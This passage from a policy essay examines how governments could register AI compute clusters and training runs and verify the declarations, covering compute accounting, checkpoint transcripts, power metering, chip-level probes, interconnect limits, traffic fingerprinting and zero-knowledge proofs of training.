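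Plans can also turn out to be too small. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* described a plan to install 16,000 chips by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. By November 2026 the site had at least three times the computing capacity of that plan, even if each "GB200" meant a unit of two chips. The 16,000 chips planned for the summer were below the US rule's cluster threshold. If Oracle had relied on this plan in April 2025, its notice might have left out a cluster that would pass the threshold five months later.

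Opening dates and users also change. In April 2026, Epoch AI moved the expected opening of Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. It estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 opened in late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that they were still offline in June. OpenAI also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts before deciding to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took a 900-megawatt site next door, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. An early entry naming OpenAI as the expansion's future user would have been wrong within a couple of years.

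Developers change their training plans even more easily. OpenAI's pause in August would have made the start dates in its run entries wrong, and nobody should punish a company for delaying a run to make it safer. A registry could require companies to correct an entry within a week of a major change and to confirm when a run starts. It should penalise concealment but not honest forecasts that prove wrong. Otherwise companies might file every run they were considering, and officials would struggle to find the real ones. Entries for planned runs could expire after six months unless the developer renewed them.

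Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to early notice of runs than of clusters. Outsiders can already track a large data center from the time its site is cleared, and Epoch AI publishes its estimates for free. A planned run is much harder to see from outside. A leaked entry for one could show rivals how much a company was about to spend and roughly when its next model would be ready, while they still had time to respond. An entry for a finished model reveals less because customers are about to see the product anyway.

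McKernon and colleagues would limit secrecy problems by collecting little information and keeping nearly all of it confidential. For planned runs, a registrar could collect even less at first: the developer, the site, the starting model, the planned compute, the start date and a contact person. The company could keep the details of its training methods to itself and submit test results once they exist. A leak would still do some damage by revealing when and where a company planned to train a model, but it would not reveal how to build the model.

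## Matching declared training runs to a cluster's capacity

A developer that lies in one registry entry has to make the related entries agree with the lie, because officials who hold the cluster, training run and model entries can compare them. The cluster entry shows the most computation the developer could have done on that cluster, the training run entries show how the developer says it used that computation, and each model is the claimed result of particular runs.

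At 40% utilisation, the example cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If its operator declares a single run of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for that period, about two-thirds of the capacity has no declared use. The chips may have served customers, stood idle or trained a second model. Finding this gap requires both a list of runs and a list of clusters. If the operator instead declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure exceeds what the chips could do in 90 days even at full 16-bit speed. Either the developer used 8-bit numbers or other machines, or the figure is wrong.

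A hash can link a model's registry entry to the entry for its training run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the registered weights differs from the hash of the run's last checkpoint, the developer has changed the weights since that checkpoint, perhaps in another, unregistered run.

### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking such declarations into four parts. Their RAND working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review, covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

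1. the declared uses are accurate, so the developer really produced the declared model from the declared data and code;
2. the declared uses follow the rules, such as a ban on certain training data;
3. the declared clusters have no large undeclared uses;
4. no large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four claims are true, nobody can have broken the rules with a large number of AI chips. But a developer that wants to cheat only has to defeat one check and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden clusters, the developer would build a hidden cluster, so the whole system would catch the developer 40% of the time.

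It could also split a violation, doing some of the computation on a hidden cluster and the rest in undeclared hours on a known one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

Some rules need fewer checks. A cap on how many chips a country may own requires only a search for undeclared clusters, since the cap doesn't limit how declared clusters are used. A registry of runs that sets no rules for training can skip most of the second check, but it needs the other three to show that its entries are true and that none are missing.

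### Shavit's scheme for checking a run

The best-known method for checking declared runs comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to detect forbidden training runs without seeing companies' data or models. His scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, each AI chip pauses briefly and saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. It also records a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it.
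2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints from along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must provide a transcript of the run that produced those weights.
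5. Inspectors recompute a few short parts of the transcript to see whether it is genuine.
6. They use the confirmed transcript to work out how much compute the run took, what data it used and whether it followed the rules.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds only part of the weights. Even that part contains millions or billions of numbers, and another run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones, so a single copy saved from one chip can identify the run. The chip saves copies at random times because a developer that knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

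If the developer has committed to a checkpoint and to the data that came next, inspectors can repeat a few training steps from that checkpoint and get the same result apart from rounding differences. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and small variations in the hardware would make the two runs diverge. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that runs with different random starting weights end with different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare with.

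To protect trade secrets, inspectors would test the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript. It would then load the real files onto the cluster, and the inspectors would learn whether the files matched the hashes and passed the tests.

### How many chips to inspect

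Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. He assumed that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year. At full speed, they perform about 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. A randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of being one of them, and a 95% chance of having saved at least one copy in the past month. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 59 inspections over the year are enough:

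1 − (1 − 0.038)^59 ≈ 0.90

Shavit's own figure is 60. Smaller runs take far more inspections because they use fewer chips.

| Compute of the forbidden training (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year at full speed | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (about GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

These figures count only training beyond the legal limit, because a copy saved before that point doesn't prove a violation. A developer that stopped just past the limit would probably escape detection. Inspectors could address this by aiming to detect runs half the permitted size.

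Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Gaps in the scheme

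A saved copy does not show whether it came from a large or small run, so developers would have to keep transcripts for every run on the monitored chips, including those far too small to register. This would be much more demanding than filing a few entries a year. Shavit thought companies would accept an overhead of 1% of their training compute much more easily than one of 20%.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and a chip can't easily detect which kind of job it is running. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from saving copies. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the owner allowed them to monitor.

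A developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. A registry that also lists fine-tuning can't require this, since fine-tuning starts from an existing model. It could instead require each entry to name the run and checkpoint it started from, and then add up the compute across the linked runs.

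Shavit also suggested that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, which would make it harder to invent a transcript afterwards. But in much reinforcement learning, the model generates training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. This gap has become more important as companies have used more of their computation for reinforcement learning.

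### What researchers have built since 2023

The hardest unsolved problem in Shavit's design was how to recognise a fake transcript. His method of recomputing short parts came from "proof-of-learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool proof-of-learning.

A developer can cheat by joining the records of two different runs and presenting them as one. Only the join is false, so inspectors who recompute a few random parts will probably miss it. Inspectors therefore also need quick tests that cover the whole transcript. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed one in 2023. Models briefly memorize the data they have just trained on, so each checkpoint should show signs of having memorized the data listed just before it in the transcript.

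This test is poor at detecting extra data, because a model can have memorized everything in the transcript and still have trained on other data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that detects both added and missing data. After every training step, their software computes a compact fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed record that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed. It also reruns a random 1% of the steps during training and checks the results.

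Checking 1% of the steps is likely to catch large changes but not small ones. If each step has an independent 1% chance of selection, a developer that falsified 100 steps would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of escaping detection. With 300 falsified steps, the chance falls to about 5%. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly all attempts to slip in enough data to affect the model's behaviour. In their main test of a model with two billion parameters, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

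They call it the first such system practical for models with more than a billion parameters. Earlier cryptographic proofs of training were far slower. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes up to a second per training step for a model with only ten million parameters.

The evidence comes from tests much smaller than frontier training. The tests used two GPUs at a time, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust one another's results, and its practical version depends on the developer being unable to break into a disguised program running on its own machine. A government with skilled hackers might be able to break in. Each record also covers only one run, so a developer could provide a perfect record of that run and not disclose another in the same building.

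Baker and colleagues kept the idea of recomputing parts of a run but did not want to depend on the chips' own records, because they doubted that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined state. They proposed adding outside evidence from network taps, power meters and employees. In 2025 they wrote that many of the technologies still had to be built or properly tested.

### One month's account for 100,000 chips

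Transcripts can confirm the training runs that a developer declares. *Compute accounting* is a way to look for undeclared runs by comparing a cluster's declared uses with its capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold. The developer would show that none of its jobs contributed to such a run and that those jobs together used the full capacity of its data centres.

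Suppose an operator has registered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Over 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the cluster performs:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

If inspectors can confirm 99% of this, the remaining 1% is about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as 1,000 of the chips could do in the month. Whether that matters depends on the rule the inspectors are enforcing.

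| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Share of the month's computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California's and New York's laws | 97% |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 10% |
| 10^24 | MIRI's ban on training | 1% |
| 10^23 | MIRI's ban on post-training | 0.1% |
| 10^22 | MIRI's duty to report | 0.01% |

An account that leaves 1% of a cluster's computation unexplained is more than accurate enough for California's threshold, since the missing part is only a hundredth of a run that the law covers. The same 1% could hide a training run that MIRI's draft treaty forbids, or ten forbidden rounds of post-training. The threshold therefore determines how accurate the accounts must be. A government that can explain only 90% of what its clusters do can enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP reasonably well, but not one of 10^24.

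Small gaps also add up. A developer that hid 1% of this cluster's work every month would pass the European threshold in just under ten months, though it would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. With ten such clusters, it could reach 10^26 in under ten months. Officials should therefore keep a running total of each company's unexplained computation across months and clusters.

The same percentage of undeclared work also amounts to more computation on a larger cluster. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene had about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents by November 2026. At 40% utilisation, 1% of its monthly computation is slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model that the EU would presume to have systemic risk.

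### Why utilisation is a problem

The account above assumes that everyone agrees on the 40% utilisation figure, but Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software.

If the operator declares 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP but inspectors believe that good software would have reached 45% utilisation, the cluster could have done about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP more. The operator may have inefficient software, or may have finished the declared work early and used the spare time for something else. To keep the unexplained compute to 1% of the declared total, inspectors would have to know the achievable utilisation to within 0.4 percentage points.

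Inspectors could assume that every job ran about as efficiently as anyone could manage. This would make it hard for a dishonest operator to hide work, but an honest operator with slow software couldn't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators improve their software, perhaps for a fee, since greater efficiency would lower the operators' power bills. A government might still dislike helping a rival in this way.

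Bills for rented chips offer a partial check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies compare their estimate of each customer's computation with the chip-hours they billed. A customer is unlikely to pay for thousands of chips it doesn't use. But the bills only show how long the chips were rented, not how much computation they did.

Chips also repeat some operations during training because this can be more efficient than keeping the results in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator honestly declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times MIRI's limit. The account therefore has to specify whether it covers only the operations that the training method requires or all the operations that the chips performed.

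A dishonest operator could claim repeated work that never took place, declare the same job twice, or submit a program full of useless operations and then run a shorter version. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors search for near-duplicate jobs and check the code for unnecessary steps, but they expect useless operations to be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

### Inference, idle chips and small jobs

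Most clusters do more than train large models. Inference is especially hard to account for because chips that serve users often work well below full speed. Suppose 25,000 of the 100,000 chips serve users at 10% utilisation. In 30 days they perform about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the operator could do the same work with 6,250 chips at 40% utilisation, it could secretly use the other 18,750 for training. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the month, nearly twice the European threshold.

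Inspectors could test declared inference by putting a random sample of users' questions to the declared model and comparing its answers with those the users received. The operator would have to store the questions, which Baker and colleagues estimate would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data. But the questions may contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies let customers opt out of such storage. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

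The European Commission counts much of the computation used to generate synthetic data towards the training total of the model that learns from it, so some inference also belongs to a training run. The run's entry should therefore list the inference that produced its data. Otherwise, the same computation might be counted twice or not at all.

Idle chips leave another gap between declared training runs and a cluster's capacity, because operators have to repair machines, wait for new jobs and keep some chips in reserve. If 5% of the chips in the example were idle all month, they could have performed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or five times MIRI's limit. The operator should list idle hours like any other use, and inspectors would need independent evidence, such as power readings, that the chips were idle.

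If a registry lists only large runs, the declared runs won't add up to a cluster's capacity, even when every declaration is honest. Most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 reportedly went to experiments, which would not appear in a registry with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A registry could list large runs individually and include monthly totals for everything else, divided into small training jobs, inference, other computing and idle time. Inspectors would then test a sample from each group. They could also check whether the reported uses are plausible. Baker and colleagues, for example, would be suspicious of a large AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

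An unexplained amount of compute is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating. Baker and colleagues propose asking for clarification first, then investigating the cluster more closely. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A registrar without such powers could still ask for the records and tell other authorities if the operator refused.

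### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Compute accounting resembles the way the IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear facilities and the material in them. Inspectors take the amount at the beginning of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount at the end. A small percentage error at a large plant can conceal enough material for a weapon, just as a forbidden run can fit within 1% of a large cluster's work.

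The IAEA tries to establish that declarations are both "correct" and "complete", and Baker and colleagues developed their four checks from these two criteria. For AI, a declaration is correct if the declared uses are accurate, and complete if there are no undeclared uses or clusters. The agency also compares buildings with their declared designs, partly to check for hidden rooms or pipes. AI inspectors could look for hidden server rooms in the same way.

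The comparison with nuclear material fails because computation leaves no material to measure. When the IAEA's results are unclear, it can measure all the material again, a process the agency describes as "time consuming and costly". AI inspectors can recount a cluster's chips but not the operations those chips performed last month. For those, they have to rely on records made at the time, so if a developer doesn't keep them, the only evidence may be lost.

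The amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon also stays much the same from year to year, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. If it falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the permitted gap in the accounts would have to shrink to a ninth of its size in two years to give the same protection.

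## What inspections, meters and chips can confirm

Compute accounting needs evidence beyond the developer's own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on companies' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Inspectors could get better evidence by visiting data centres, metering their electricity, limiting or recording their network traffic, or using chips that record how much computation they perform. Some of these methods need little more than permission to enter a building, while others exist only as designs.

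### Visiting the site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, exchanging signals between an AI chip and servers in known places could show roughly where the chip is, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. According to the paper's forecast, a secure version of this would take at least two years to develop. Until then, an inspector can visit the building and read the chip's serial number.

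Owners would declare where their chips are, and inspectors would check a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Governments have already accepted this kind of shared monitoring in nuclear weapons treaties. The study rates a registry of chip owners and locations as feasible in less than a year.

Inspectors can check for missing chips with a small sample. If an operator registers 10,000 chips but 500 are no longer there, inspectors who ask to see 59 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^59). If only 100 are missing, they need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Sampling from the registry can't find unregistered chips, so inspectors would also have to walk through the building and look for machines that aren't on the list.

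An inspector's visit can confirm most of a cluster's registry entry: the address, the number and type of chips, and the cables between them. The first count of existing chips would be hard because companies already own millions of AI chips that nobody has tracked centrally. New chips are easier to count because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

The study assumes that governments worldwide have the political will to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, and compares that will to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A national registrar needs much less political will, because a parliament can give its inspectors a right of entry.

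### What governments would have to build

Site visits alone can't confirm how a cluster's chips are used. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates what else governments would need. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that militaries would use AI for secret work.

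On those assumptions, they judged that governments could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires two things:

- simple, single-purpose verification devices in the data centres;
- a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together, where software could check each side's secret data without showing it to the other.

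Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside AI chips in as little as several months. Older factories could make these devices, and both sides could inspect or jointly produce them. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity. They would also be harder to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

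These estimates are expert judgements about projects that nobody has completed. The estimate of several months is for the devices. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at large scale are still unclear.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

An electricity meter is fairly easy to add to an existing building, and the operator's software can't change its readings. It measures energy, which depends on the number of operations in a simple way:

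**energy = energy per operation × operations + overhead**

Inspectors don't know the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the data, and the chip's clock speed and voltage. A single energy reading is therefore consistent with many different operation counts.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. They calculated the largest amount of undeclared work that a perfect meter could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, which is possible because chips work faster in some formats than in others. When they tried to deceive the meter, they hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity.

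The share fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case, where inspectors could rerun the declared work under known operating conditions. The table applies these shares to 100,000 H100s over 30 days. The results are only illustrative because H100s may behave differently from A100s.

| Evidence | Share of capacity | Undeclared work the meter can't rule out (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power alone, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
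| Power alone, hidden in the test | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Power plus reruns of declared work | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

A meter combined with reruns could help enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at such a cluster, though the uncertainty from one month would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Without reruns, the meter can't rule out a full run of 10^26 FLOP.

A meter also can't confirm a run's declared total. Kimpson and colleagues had to assume that the declared work took place, because other work could have used the same energy. Inspectors would need a different method, such as recomputing parts of the run, to test that assumption.

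### Telling training from inference by power

Power readings are better evidence of the type of work than of the amount. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so the cluster's power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips that serve many users at once don't share a rhythm like this.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of whole data centres and wrote software to follow the rhythm that training produces in it, even when the rhythm's speed drifts. If the operator did not try to hide training, the software detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Simpler tests that looked for a fixed rhythm did much worse. One detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% once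 the rhythm drifted slightly.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that only served users. The researchers also combined the readings from a whole day and set the daily false-alarm rate at 0.1%. At that rate, an inspectorate watching 100 sites would get a false alarm about every ten days. The daily test still caught 87% of training runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers tried, and that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a small model to the same standard.

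All these power readings came from a simulation. Its training patterns are based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference patterns themselves and have not compared them with real ones. The software also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so another program with a regular cycle could trigger it. If a site may legally train small models, inspectors can't tell from the rhythm alone whether a run is above the legal threshold.

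The method is therefore most useful for a cluster registered as only running finished models. An alarm would contradict that registration, whatever the size of the training run.

### Probes on individual chips

The signal is clearer close to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer NVIDIA chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognizable mainly by the moment in each step when the chip updates the model's weights.

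They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For each test, they gave the software examples of only the other three disguises. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth in 48% to 88% of recordings, or at least 98% with an additional rule. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. But inspectors would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence at the site.

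This approach depends on having examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work and flagged anything unlike it. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The software learned only from recordings of an idle chip and of a chip serving a model, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training.

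Stronger evidence comes from a separate test day, when the software ran continuously. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time.

The monitor's reliability depends on its baseline, the recording of permitted work. An incomplete baseline causes obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which any inspector would have noticed. A corrupt baseline can go unnoticed. If training takes place during the recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal while raising no alarms about permitted work, so the absence of alarms would not be evidence that the operator is complying.

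Kimpson proposes that inspectors witness the baseline recordings and spread them over several sessions, because a baseline from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. Kimpson also proposes that inspectors occasionally run known training to check that the alarm goes off. This training has to resemble the declared work closely, because a damaged monitor can still catch obvious training but miss subtler cases.

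An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. In the tests, ordinary programs unrelated to AI set it off almost constantly. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. False alarms could be a serious problem with many chips. If each of 100,000 chips had its own probe and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, but it suggests that inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or look for alarms on many chips at once.

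### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical on chips the operator has registered for inference. An *interconnect limit* restricts how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each group can still run its own copy of a finished model, but the groups can't easily train one model together.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates how much data groups of chips must send and receive for training and for serving users. Training a model with 671 billion parameters would require each group to send about 1.3 terabytes per step and receive the same amount, which is roughly 260 gigabytes a second in total if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips serving users needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second for the text going in and out.

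In a test on four A100s in two machines, training produced about one gigabyte of traffic a second between the machines, and inference about ten kilobytes. A limit of one megabyte a second would have prevented the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text, image and video generation all stayed below that limit.

A model's weights have to reach the chips before inference can start. Under a bandwidth limit of one megabyte a second, the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 23 days to load. Inspectors could lift the limit while they watched the operator load the model, then restore it.

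Training methods that need less communication are the main threat to this approach. In the experiment, one such method cut the traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send under the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that the limit withstood this test, but regulators might have to lower it as the methods improve. They couldn't lower it much without interfering with image generation, which peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second.

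The prototype measured traffic with software on the monitored machines, so inspectors would have to trust the operator's readings. A physical limit on traffic would be a stronger check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, and suggests that operators could install this setup with minor changes to existing equipment.

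An interconnect limit is evidence that a cluster registered as inference-only is used that way. It doesn't show which model the chips are running or what the outputs are for. A cluster that meets the limit could still generate synthetic data for a training run elsewhere.

### Recording traffic in and out of a cluster

A limit restricts only the amount of traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed in June to keep a record of its contents that inspectors could check later. Their scheme works as follows:

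1. A gateway device on the cables between the cluster and the outside world calculates a hash of the data in every message.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the messages.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching messages to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same messages.

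The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, whether the cluster sent a million messages or a trillion.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. An optical splitter divides the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can read exactly what the inspectors receive. The gateway removes unnecessary variation in the timing and labelling of messages, so neither side can use that variation to pass on hidden information.

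This design could help check both a cluster's declared uses and a model's registry entry. The stored messages would include the questions and answers needed for Baker and colleagues' test of declared inference. Matching answers from the registered weights would be good evidence that the entry describes the model in service.

The method is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of undeclared training out of the cluster through the monitored cables. It wouldn't directly stop the training itself. It works only if inspectors also watch the building closely enough to know that no other connection exists. Exact reruns also remain difficult.

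Cankaya and colleagues produced a design and a cost estimate, but not a working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two organisations, Ulyssean and Amodo, have already built prototypes of network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable.

### Counting operations inside the chip

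Chips that counted their own operations would give the most direct evidence of a run's compute. H100s already have counters for this, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers them useful where companies cooperate but weak against an operator that wants to cheat.

Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each subtracting from an allowance as the chip worked. Ten thousand of these circuits would use less than 1% of the transistors on an H100. The other would put the AI chip in a sealed case with a separate security processor that would monitor everything entering or leaving the chip.

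Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records were ready to use, while secure counting inside chips still required research. The methods a treaty would need most were generally the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the new feature. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

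A sealed case could be ready sooner because technicians could add it to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, plus about a year to produce and fit. But technicians can fit cases only to chips they can find, so this plan also relies on a good registry of clusters.

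No chip is likely to withstand tampering by a determined government that has it in its own laboratory. Ansari therefore recommends *tamper-evident* hardware, which shows signs of interference, as IAEA seals do on nuclear equipment. This is a more realistic standard, though someone still has to visit and check for those signs.

Even a perfect counter would show only how many operations a chip had performed. To check a training run's registry entry, inspectors would have to add up the counts from thousands of chips, subtract the operations used for other work, and decide whether to count operations that the chips repeated to save memory.

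### Cryptographic proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a run followed its registered plan or stayed below a compute threshold while keeping the model's design secret.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a system for verifying training runs. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the model. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, and an independent device would record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor would then choose steps to check, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the registered data and model led to the recorded results.

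The developer would have to keep many copies of the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy is about 810 gigabytes, so saving one at each of 100 steps would take about 81 terabytes. The training software would also have to give exactly the same result each time, which usually makes it slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total extra cost at 2% to 10% of the training budget, or $2 million to $10 million for a run that costs $100 million.

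These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Earlier systems handled models of up to about 13 billion parameters and could prove only inference or a single step of a light form of fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that such proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. The new proposal aims to avoid most of that cost by checking selected parts of the work, but it leaves thirteen research and engineering problems open.

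Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until around mid-2029. The first version would cover only pre-training at one site, and would exclude reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each word. It could not have covered GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in more than one data centre. Like Liu and Sharma's records, a proof would not show whether the developer had declared every run.

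### Keeping inspections confidential

Companies and governments have good reasons to object to inspectors, who might learn trade secrets or see military work. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between openness and security the central political problem for some agreements. Sensors can also reveal more than the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, and even users' text.

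The simplest safeguard is to collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their software worked almost as well with one reading in 256. An agreement could cap the sampling rate and require recordings to stay at the site, so that only alarms leave it. Measuring the whole facility a few times a second should reveal less than putting a probe on each chip. Checking interconnect limits requires measuring only the amount of traffic, not its contents.

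Some checks, such as rerunning a training step, need the real data. The neutral data centre would handle these much as Shavit's trusted cluster would, giving inspectors only the results. The facility would be an obvious target for spies, so both sides would have to guard it and agree on every program that ran there.

Confidential computing is another option, and some leading AI chips already support it. The chip protects data while processing it, and each side can confirm which program is running. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable states. Confidential computing may therefore be ready for use in a national registry before it is ready for a treaty between rival states.

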